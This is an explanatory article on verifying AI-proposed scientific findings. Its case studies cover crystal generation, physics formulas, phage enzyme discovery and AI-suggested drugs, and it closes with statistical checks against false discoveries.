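Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures intended to have a property the user specifies. Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) reported in *MatterGen* that the model's structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generators. To test the model, the team asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr₂O₆, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals.

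The MatterGen team knew about the problem of disorder. Microsoft's *MatterGen: A new paradigm of materials design* describes an algorithm that treats two ordered structures as one if they approximate the same disordered crystal. The paper calls TaCr₂O₆ novel but notes that tantalum and chromium were disordered in the sample.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the compound was already known. In 1971, chemists reported an oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. That oxide is in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check, and three ordered versions of it are in the training data. Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's diffraction data starting from the known oxide and got a better match. The original fit had set the atoms' vibration to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition.

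| | Tantalum, as a share of the metal atoms |
|---|---|
| Compound that MatterGen proposed | 33% |
| Sample, by Juelsholt's fit | 43% (± 2) |
| Oxide known since 1971 | 50% |

By this estimate, the sample is closer to the known oxide than to the prediction, but it matches neither. Juelsholt's description of the two as identical is therefore too strong, though both belong to the same known series of tantalum-chromium oxides. He cautions that his estimate may be off because the MatterGen team did not describe its instrument, and he suggests measuring the sample again. He did not contact the team before publishing.

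Chemists disagree about whether a new composition in a known series counts as a new material, since slight changes in the proportions can produce endless examples. Juelsholt would count one if it opened up an unexplored part of the series or had a particularly valuable property. The test compound does neither, and the 1971 oxide resists compression better, at 181 gigapascals.

This case is weak evidence of how often MatterGen's other proposals are already known. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the published proposals except some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had themselves described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. But TaCr₂O₆ was the only compound Zeni's team made to show that the model worked.

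*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, calls disorder a difficult failure mode for current generators and describes a newer one that learns directly from disordered structures. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) describes a collection of 14.6 million structures, with duplicates removed by comparing structural fingerprints. The comparison excludes crystals with fractional occupancies, and any structure without a match counts as new. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal could therefore still enter the collection as a discovery.

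### Checks before a crystal counts as new

The easiest check is a search for earlier reports, which should come before any synthesis. The search has to cover disordered versions and neighbouring compositions as well as exact formulas, and it has to go beyond databases. A disordered form of one A-Lab target, MgCuP₂O₇, was missing from the main database of inorganic crystals, but chemists had described it in 1990.

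Researchers should then list the known compounds that could form and plan a measurement that would tell them apart from the target. For the target MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the predicted order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Starting slightly lower would have tested the prediction directly. Neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so they can sometimes distinguish two elements that X-rays cannot. Neutron measurements on an earlier phosphate showed that nickel and zinc were partly ordered.

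Researchers need to measure composition separately because a diffraction pattern gives only indirect evidence of which elements are present and in what amounts. Several chemical societies require composition data for new compounds. The usual methods average over the whole sample, so they can mislead when the sample is a mixture. A sample that was 51% target would have met the A-Lab's threshold for success, but its average composition would be weak evidence of the target's composition.

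Finally, an expert should refine some of the patterns by hand and check that the fitted values are physically possible. Dairaghi writes in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the A-Lab group's newer software sends ambiguous results to a human. That helps, but it will miss errors in the results the software classifies as clear, so the expert should also check a random sample of those.

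Such a sample can be small enough that checking it barely slows the laboratory. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* puts the A-Lab's speed at about 100 times that of a human researcher, but the lab would lose that advantage if an expert had to analyse every product. If two thirds of the identifications are doubtful, as the critics estimated for the A-Lab, five random patterns will include at least one doubtful case more than 99% of the time. If only 10% are wrong, an expert would need to check 29 patterns for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

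## Physics cases: proposed laws and formulas that were put to the test

In physics, an AI can propose a claim about nature, like the disputed claims about what a crystal powder contained, or a claim about what a theory implies, such as a formula for a particle collision. Mathematics alone can settle only the second kind. In the cases below, a neural network's force law passed several checks, an AI model proved a formula that another had guessed, and a language model's test for new theories turned out to test the wrong property.

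### Forces between dust particles

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with fine solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. The particles become negatively charged and repel one another. But positive ions also stream past each particle and form a wake beneath it, which can attract a lower particle. Two particles therefore do not always push on each other equally.

Physicists have approximations for these forces but no exact law, so nobody could look up the answer as they could in the planetary-orbit experiments. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, tried to infer the forces from the particles' movements. They floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma and tracked them with a laser. Their model splits each particle's horizontal acceleration into three parts:

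acceleration = push from other particles + push from the surroundings − drag × velocity

A separate neural network estimates each part. The team trained the three networks together on nine tenths of each recording and tested them on the rest, where R² was above 0.99 in all five experiments.

Yu and colleagues point out that this score shows only that the sum of the three parts is right. If the model overestimated both the repulsion between particles and the force that holds them together, the two errors could cancel. To check the parts separately, the team estimated each particle's mass in two ways.

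One estimate of mass came from drag. In a thin gas, the drag coefficient of these spheres is 12.2 times the pressure in pascals, divided by the diameter in micrometres. At 1 pascal, a coefficient of 0.95 per second implies a diameter of 12.8 micrometres and, given the density of the plastic, a mass of about 1.65 nanograms. The check is demanding because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a coefficient 10% too low would make the estimated mass 37% too high.

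The other estimate came from the forces between particles. Two particles at the same height do push on each other equally, so the lighter one accelerates more. In one pair the accelerations differed by a factor of 2.6, which means one particle had 2.6 times the mass of the other. These comparisons give only relative masses, so the team set the scale with the manufacturer's figure for the largest spheres.

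The two estimates agreed closely, which would be unlikely if the networks had divided up the forces wrongly. However, the estimates are not fully independent, because they come from the same recordings and both networks identify a particle's size by its average height (heavier particles float lower).

The model also contradicted standard theory. Under that theory, a particle's charge should be proportional to its diameter, and so to its mass raised to the power 1/3. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. At 0.80, a particle with eight times the mass would carry about 5.3 times the charge instead of twice as much. The theory also implies that the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion should depend only on the plasma, but this distance was almost three times as long for some pairs of large particles as for small ones.

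To check whether their method had created these effects, the researchers applied it to simulated particles that obeyed the standard rules. This null model gave a power of 0.31, close to the true 1/3. It also gave nearly the same distance for large and small particles (0.48 to 0.52 millimetres), although the true distance in the simulation was 0.8 millimetres. The method therefore underestimates the distance but does not make it depend on particle size.

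Yu and colleagues cannot explain the extra charge. Its link to pressure suggests that collisions in the gas are responsible, but in theory collisions should lower the power. One laboratory made all five recordings, so a replication in another laboratory, using a different method to measure the charges, would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called a scattering amplitude, which they usually find by adding up one term for each way the collision could happen. The number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but sometimes nearly all of them cancel, leaving a short formula.

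Physicists have long found such formulas by guessing from small cases. Parke and Taylor guessed one in 1986, and Berends and Giele later proved it. *New QCD Results from String Theory* extended a five-gluon calculation into a conjecture for any number of gluons. Mahlon later proved the conjecture, as Edward Witten notes in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space*.

This time a language model made the guess. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. According to a standard argument, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero when only one gluon has minus helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They calculated the amplitudes in that situation for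 up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms.

When one gluon decays into the others, these expressions become much shorter. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude for four gluons is

A = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) × ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

In this set-up, a single number describes each gluon's direction, and each s is +1 or −1 depending on which of two gluons has the larger number. Each additional gluon adds one similar factor. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that the pattern continues for any number of gluons, so the amplitude is always −1, 0 or 1.

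A pattern that holds in small cases can fail in larger ones. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31. Checking cases numerically, one at a time, can reveal such a failure. The original four-gluon expression was ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄). If the outgoing gluons have equal energies and directions 0, 3 and 1, then s₁₂ and s₂₃ are −1 while s₃₄ and s₄₁ are +1, and both expressions give −1.

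A single proof shows that the two four-gluon expressions agree in every case. They differ by ¼(s₁₂ − s₂₃)(s₃₄ − s₄₁), so they disagree only if both brackets are nonzero. That would require either a circular ordering, in which each gluon's number is larger than the next all the way round, or three outgoing gluons whose numbers are all larger or all smaller than the incoming one's. The incoming gluon's number is an average of the other three, so neither can happen.

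An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture for any number of gluons. Guevara and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, then checked the formula by hand using Berends and Giele's method, which is equivalent to adding up all the original terms.

They also checked a limiting case. When one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the remaining gluons times a known factor. When this happens to the last gluon in the four-gluon formula, the result is ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃), the correct three-gluon amplitude, times ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁), the known factor. The formula also has the required symmetries, such as changing at most its sign when the order of the gluons is reversed. A wrong formula could pass all of these checks by luck, but that is unlikely.

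No collider can test the result, because the required alignment cannot occur in ordinary spacetime. It needs complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. The formula is a fact about the theory of gluons and adds no evidence that the theory is true. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), by other physicists, cites the work as confirming an earlier conjecture that these amplitudes are nonzero only for special momenta.

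### A test of the wrong property

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the physicist Stephen Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea of his paper *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B. In the paper, Hsu asked whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. In a nonlinear theory, unlike in ordinary, linear quantum mechanics, the law by which a system changes depends on the system's current state.

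Under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Physicists can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and a theory's predictions must not depend on which way they choose. GPT-5 suggested turning this requirement into a test. The test moves the present forward slightly at one place and then at a distant one, and compares the result with that of making the same two moves in the opposite order. If the results differ, the theory violates relativity.

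Two of the three nonlinear theories that Hsu examined failed. The third, based on a proposal by Steven Weinberg, passed if one assumes that the order of distant operations makes no difference. Hsu argued that a nonlinear theory cannot satisfy that assumption, so the third fails too.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the test to linear theories as well. A theory is local if the law at each point depends only on what is at that point.

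| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes, on Hsu's assumption | Fails |

The result depends on whether the theory is local, not on whether it is linear, so the test does not detect nonlinearity.

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real difficulty with Weinberg's theory in 1990 and 1991. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share two particles with opposite but undetermined spins. The average spin of Bob's particle is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's average becomes −1. In Weinberg's theory, the law for Bob's particle depends on that average, so Alice's measurement immediately changes how his particle behaves, which she could use to signal faster than light. GPT-5's test leaves out both measurement and the link between the particles.

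Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, rederived the condition by a more standard method and found that the local nonlinear theory does satisfy it. He also found a mistake in Hsu's argument by applying it to the ordinary linear theory. Hsu had applied the same time evolution to both the state and the measured quantities, and the two cancelled, so no average would ever change.

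Both critics reject Hsu's argument, but they differ on Weinberg's theory. Oppenheim says it violates relativity, while Diósi says it permits faster-than-light signals but still gives the same predictions however one slices spacetime. Hsu's question is still worth studying because physicists have not given up on nonlinear theories. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, propose one in which a measurement affects only places that light from it could reach, which prevents faster-than-light signals.

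Hsu similarly noted, in reply to Oppenheim's post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that the test rules out a theory by Kaplan and Rajendran that was designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. He suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, partly agrees, calling the idea neat and potentially useful against theories with hidden nonlocality. But a linear theory with the same kind of delayed influence also fails the test, so the failure cannot be attributed to nonlinearity. Kajuri also cites a 1994 result, not mentioned in Hsu's paper, that the slice-by-slice method breaks down even for the simplest quantum field. Hsu replied that the result does not affect small steps, and the two have not resolved the disagreement.

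The error got past several checks. Hsu had used separate AI models to propose and verify each step, and the journal's referees had accepted the paper. Oppenheim then asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review it, and none found the error until he pointed them to it. Newer models might do better. Checking the algebra line by line was unlikely to reveal that the test measured the wrong thing, but applying the test to a linear nonlocal theory would have revealed this quickly.

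The referees may also not have known that the idea came from an AI. In the paper's acknowledgements, Hsu says he used AI models mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work. A reader of the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* objected that Hsu had disclosed the AI's larger role only elsewhere.

### When the answer key is wrong

An expert's own solution can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it solved 46. Each agent ran only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from 89% to nearly 100%.

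Astra's score initially looked lower because its answers to several other problems differed from the key. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and every corrected answer matched Astra's.

If an answer key has four wrong answers out of 50 and an agent makes one mistake, on a different problem, they disagree on five problems, and the key is wrong on four of them. The agent is right 98% of the time but scores 90%. A perfect agent would score 92%, while one that made only the experts' four mistakes would score 100%. Once agents are about as accurate as the experts who write the key, a disagreement no longer shows who is wrong, but it is a reason to redo the calculation. An ambiguous question may also cause a disagreement. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and they allowed for the different choices agents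 had made.

Rechecking only the disagreements inflates the agent's score. It can raise the score but never lower it, because it misses errors that the agent and the key share. Shared errors are plausible here because some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their problems. Someone should also redo a random sample of the problems on which the agent and the key agree, without seeing either answer.

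Redoing a calculation is most useful when the second derivation is independent, because a different route is unlikely to repeat the same mistake. Two derivations with unrelated errors will rarely give the same wrong number, but two that copy the same faulty formula will. AI checkers with shared blind spots pose a similar problem. On one problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime, although the problem had four dimensions. A reviewer who saw only those two attempts might have taken the shared method as a sign that it was correct.

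Astra failed only one problem, the one most like discovering a law. The problem gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, and no other agent solved it either. The person who set the problem had started from the equation, which is much easier than finding the equation from the curve. One failure is too little evidence of a general weakness, and this problem also depended on a loose reading of its wording.

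Success on the other 49 does not show that an agent can find true theories. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only after constructing a theory and choosing a question to answer with it. One of their problems concerns black holes in a kind of curved spacetime unlike our universe, so a correct answer does not describe any real object.

### Checking the derivation and checking the world

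The checks in these cases detect different mistakes, and only some of them can show that a theory is false.

| Check | Example | What it can detect | Does it test the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting case | One gluon's energy falls to zero | Conflict with a known result | Only if the known result comes from observation |
| Symmetry | Reversing the order of the gluons | Dependence on something that should not matter | Only if experiments support the symmetry |
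| Independent derivation | Diósi's new calculation | Mistakes in the algebra or set-up | No |
| Numerical calculation | Simulated dust with known charges | Errors in the cases calculated | No |
| New measurement | Dust movements kept back from training | False predictions, including those from false premises | Yes |

Checking limiting cases and symmetries usually takes the least work, so it should come first. A proof then establishes the gluon formula, and a proof checker such as Lean could confirm each step. Mathematics alone cannot establish the force law for the dust particles. Even a new measurement tests only the predictions it covers, so the individual forces still had to be checked despite the near-perfect fit to held-out movements.

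These cases cannot show how often AI proposals in physics succeed, because researchers report successes more readily than failures. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe where the model fell short as well as where it helped, but they chose examples in which it had produced something new. Guevara and colleagues do not say how many other formulas language models had guessed wrongly. Publicity also affects which errors are found. Hsu's paper attracted close scrutiny after Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted it, but researchers might never have checked an equally mistaken paper with an independent derivation if nobody had promoted it. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to fix a list of open problems in advance and record every proposal an AI system made, including those they abandoned.

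## Biology and medicine cases: proposed mechanisms, enzymes and drugs

Physicists could prove the gluon formula, but biologists have to test a proposed mechanism or drug in living material. Quick tests usually use a stand-in, such as cells in a dish, for what biologists want to know about, such as a patient. AI proposals in biology therefore vary widely in how much support they have, and a claim can be well supported in one respect but untested in another.

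### A match with an unpublished answer

In its best-known success, Co-Scientist matched José Penadés's unpublished explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. The elements, called cf-PICIs, build heads to hold their DNA but don't build tails. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail attaches to a bacterium and largely determines which species the phage can enter.

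An unpublished answer works like held-out data because the system cannot have had access to it, but here the system did have access to most of the findings behind the answer. The researchers had given it their 2023 paper, which reported that these elements take tails from phages. At the time, they thought an element could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist, adding that the system had put the bits together.

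From there, it was a short step to infer that the elements could enter different species by stealing different tails, since tails determine which species a phage can enter. The team's belief about where the elements get their tails had made that step look impossible. Co-Scientist may not have accounted for this supposed limit. That helped here because the limit was not real, but a system that fails to account for real limits will propose mechanisms that cannot work.

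The match shows that the system can combine published findings into a hypothesis worth an expert's time. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 2.5%. The researchers also chose the question and the background papers after they knew the answer, whereas a scientist with an open problem does not know which paper contains the missing information.

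A more informative test would collect unpublished results from many laboratories. For each one, a colleague who had not seen the result would write the question and choose the papers. Running Co-Scientist again without the 2023 paper would also show how much of the answer that paper supplied. The team did compare the system with other language models, and reports that some of Co-Scientist's other high-ranked hypotheses led to new research in its laboratories.

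The experiments, not the match, established the mechanism. Without them, a laboratory would have had a ranked list of hypotheses and no way to know that the first one was right.

### The enzyme system in phage DNA

In September 2026, another AI finding in phages led to a dispute over who had seen it first. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

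*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other unusual features. Their transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

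The pattern in the DNA is the best-supported part of the finding, because anyone with the sequence can look for it. DNA has four letters, so two unrelated stretches of 200 letters match at about 50 positions by chance, which cannot plausibly explain a long row of similar units. Yoon and colleagues also found that the array was highly active when a *Staphylococcus* phage infected bacteria, and that its units appeared as separate RNA molecules.

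The system's function is unknown. Its layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody has shown that ART edits anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report, whose authors write that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". A late-October version of Anthropic's announcement still described the function as unknown. Establishing a system's function can take many years. Researchers reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but the experiment that established its role in bacterial immunity came in 2007.

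Anthropic claims less novelty than the headline suggests. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and the partner gene. The company later said it knew of no published work describing the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." Both statements can be true, since scientists often know things they have not yet published.

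Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published the finding, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on the information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists could not see them. Mestre later told CNN that he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

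Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who saw the repeats first, but not how Claude came to notice them. The transcripts show what the agents looked at, but not what the model had learned in training. Yoon and colleagues found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, it is plausible that Claude noticed this array without Mestre's files. To rule out that it had learned of the array from those files in training, someone outside the company would have to inspect the training data.

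The answer would affect how much evidence the case provides about an AI system's ability to find things nobody has told it about, but not whether ART exists.

The search ran without human intervention and produced written reports for human reviewers. According to the technical report, the authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, and human scientists did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. All six work for Anthropic, so an outside laboratory should repeat the experiments. Following up the other 19 reports would also help, because one interesting result out of 20 means something different if the rest were errors than if nobody has looked at them.

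### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist has also proposed treatments whose effects nobody knew in advance. In liver fibrosis, scar tissue replaces working liver. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, compared the drugs the system chose to treat it with two he chose himself. According to Google DeepMind (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs reduced fibrosis, while two of the system's three did and also helped liver cells regenerate.

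The tests used organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* explains that the clusters contain several types of liver cell and develop fibrosis when exposed to TGF-beta, a molecule that promotes scarring. Guan, Fang and colleagues describe the method, which Peltz's laboratory had developed, in *Live-cell imaging of human liver fibrosis using hepatic micro-organoids*. The team used image analysis to measure toxicity as well as fibrosis, because a poison that kills the scar-forming cells would also reduce scarring.

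The system's best drug was vorinostat, a cancer treatment that Google DeepMind credits with blocking 91% of a damage response. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* specifies that vorinostat reduced by 91% the changes that TGF-beta causes in chromatin, the packaging of a cell's DNA. This does not mean that 91% of the scar tissue disappeared. Calculating such a percentage requires two controls: organoids that receive TGF-beta but no drug, which set the 0% mark, and organoids that receive neither, which set the 100% mark.

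The contest between Peltz and the system compared five drugs, three from the system and two from Peltz, and two of the five worked. If chance alone had determined which two worked, both would have been among the system's three 30% of the time. Even a perfect result, with all three of the system's drugs working and both of Peltz's failing, would have happened by chance 10% of the time, so no outcome could have passed the usual 5% threshold.

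Testing each drug on more organoids would have made the result for that drug more certain, but it would not have helped show who chooses drugs better, because the strength of that comparison depends on the number of choices tested. The full study tested 25 drugs, which provides more evidence about treatments for fibrosis than about who chooses better.

The system's two successes may also reflect a single good idea, because the drug classes that worked, HDAC inhibitors and BRD4 inhibitors, both act on how cells read their DNA. If that approach works in this assay, both classes will tend to succeed. Peltz is only one expert, and another might have chosen better or worse.

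A fair comparison would need more drugs and a third group chosen at random. If 30% of all candidate drugs reduced fibrosis in these organoids, someone who picked three at random would get at least two successes about 22% of the time. If 10% of the experts' choices and 40% of the system's choices worked, each side would need to choose about 32 drugs for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The people running the assay should also not know who chose which drug.

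Vorinostat may still be worth pursuing, but organoids have no blood circulation. Fibrosis patients might also need treatment for years, and side effects that are acceptable in a cancer drug may not be acceptable over that long a period.

### AI-suggested drugs in patients

In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues at the London company BenevolentAI suggested in The Lancet that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might treat COVID-19. They had searched a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, some of them extracted from scientific papers by software. They were looking for an approved drug that blocks AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Of the graph's 378 AAK1 blockers, 47 were approved drugs and six blocked it strongly. They chose baricitinib because an ordinary, tolerable dose should be enough to block AAK1.

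Three large randomised trials, ACTT-2, COV-BARRIER and RECOVERY, then tested it in hospital patients.

| Trial | Patients | Main endpoint | With baricitinib | Without | Deaths within 28 days, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Median time to recovery | 7 days | 8 days | 5.1%, 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | More breathing support, or death, within 28 days | 27.8% | 30.5% | 8%, 13% |
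| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Death within 28 days | 12% | 14% | 12%, 14% |

COV-BARRIER missed its main endpoint, since a gap of 2.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its large reduction in deaths was a secondary result among many outcomes measured, and would have been doubtful on its own. RECOVERY settled the matter by making death its main endpoint and enrolling five times as many patients. It found that baricitinib reduced the death rate by about 13%, compared with 43% in COV-BARRIER. When the RECOVERY team combined nine trials with almost 12,000 patients in total, the reduction was about 20%.

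The prediction that baricitinib would help was correct, but the proposed reason may not have been. The patients were already in hospital, at a stage when the immune reaction causes much of the damage. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, two other drugs that dampen that reaction, also reduced deaths in RECOVERY, and neither works by keeping the virus out of cells. Baricitinib's known effect on inflammation is therefore the more likely explanation. A trial that measures survival can show that a treatment works without showing that it works through the mechanism that led researchers to try it.

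In 2015, Christopher Gibson and colleagues looked for a drug to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. They switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood-vessel cells, trained software to recognise the resulting changes under a microscope, and screened about 2,100 compounds for any that made the cells look healthy again. One of them, tempol, reduced the number of lesions in mice by about half, and the company Recursion developed it as REC-994.

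Recursion's trial gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug met the main endpoint, which was safety. In September 2024 the company also reported a trend towards smaller lesions on brain scans at the higher dose, but no improvement in how patients felt or functioned. Patients could then continue on the drug. The longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion stopped development in May 2025.

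With only about 20 patients per group, the trial could provide little evidence for or against a benefit. If lesions shrank in 30% of untreated patients and the drug raised this to 60%, a trial of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Groups this small also produce misleading trends by chance, particularly when researchers examine several measurements and two doses.

Rentosertib shows the same difficulty at an earlier stage. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. A trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025 gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was again safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in the drug groups had at least one side effect, compared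 with 71% on placebo.

The rentosertib trial attracted attention for its lung capacity result. Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20. The published margins of error imply that the difference of about 119 millilitres could plausibly be anything from 11 millilitres worse than placebo to 248 better, so the trial does not rule out that the drug has no effect. This was also the best result of the three dosing schedules. By comparison, the main trials of nintedanib, an existing treatment, followed 1,066 patients for a year. In mid-2025, rentosertib was a reasonable candidate for a trial of that kind but not a proven treatment.

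Cell and animal results are weak evidence that a treatment will help patients, because they come from testing it in something simpler than a patient. Hydroxychloroquine, which was not an AI proposal, stopped the coronavirus in monkey kidney cells, which labs often use because viruses grow well in them. It did not work in human airway cells, where the virus can enter by another route. In the RECOVERY trial, 27% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who did not.

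Testing in animals adds a circulation and an immune system, but animals also differ from patients. A mouse with an engineered mutation develops its lesions within months, while a patient may have had them for decades. Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that only about 5% of therapies tested in animals win approval. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, so 5% probably understates how many would work, but a positive animal result clearly leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a drug will work in patients.

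### Effects that come from generated data

A trial can catch a bad drug because its measurements do not depend on the AI that proposed the drug. That protection disappears when an AI system also produces some of the data. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, August 2026) warned that generative models could make a nonexistent disease mechanism look like a discovery. It reports on an opinion article by the computational biologist Thomas Burger about omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. Burger did not run an experiment or estimate how often such false discoveries occur.

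Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, distinguishes predicting from generating. A predictive model gives one best answer, usually close to the average of similar cases. A generative model has to produce a complete, realistic example, and it fills in details that the data do not determine by drawing from the whole range of possibilities. Some of these details will be unusual, and no sharp line separates an unusual but realistic result from an impossible one. People can't spot a wrong value in a table of 20,000 genes the way they can spot a sixth finger on a generated hand.

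Generated values can create a false effect even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose two genes, A and B, are unrelated in a certain tissue. A researcher examines 100 cells, but the instrument measures B in only 30 of them. A model has learned from other tissues that B rises with A, so it fills in the other 70 values to match. The 30 real measurements show no correlation, but the full set of 100 shows a highly significant correlation of about 0.7.

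Mistaking measurement artifacts for biology is a particular risk in spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at each location in a slice of tissue and often misses genes. *From descriptive to generative* warns that when models fill in these gaps, the result may mix the two, so researchers should validate such signals independently before treating them as discoveries.

Generated samples can also make a chance difference look certain. Suppose a gene is half a standard deviation more active in ten patients than in ten healthy people. With groups this small, the p-value is about 0.28, so the difference may well be due to chance. A model trained on those 20 people then generates data for 90 more patients and 90 more healthy people. The generated data reproduce the difference, so a test on the combined groups of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.0005, even though only the original 20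 people were measured.

Burger proposes using generative models only where an undetected error cannot lead to a false discovery. Screening drug candidates meets this condition because the candidates that pass are still tested experimentally. An error in screening can waste time and money or leave a good candidate untested. He also considers it fairly safe to generate the data for a null model, because extra errors should make the null data more varied, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out.

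That last argument depends on the kind of error. If a model instead generates controls that are too similar to one another, the null data will vary too little, and ordinary differences between people will look significant. Burger allows for this by assuming that the generated data are not obviously biased. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing the variation and averages of the generated controls with those of real controls that the model has not seen.

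Protein researchers have a well-tested way to estimate errors of this kind. They identify proteins by matching measured spectra to known sequences, and they add an equal number of decoys, artificial sequences that cannot be in the sample. If the software finds 1,000 matches to real sequences and 10 to decoys, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably false. Shuffling the patient and control labels before any AI step would test a whole analysis in the same way.

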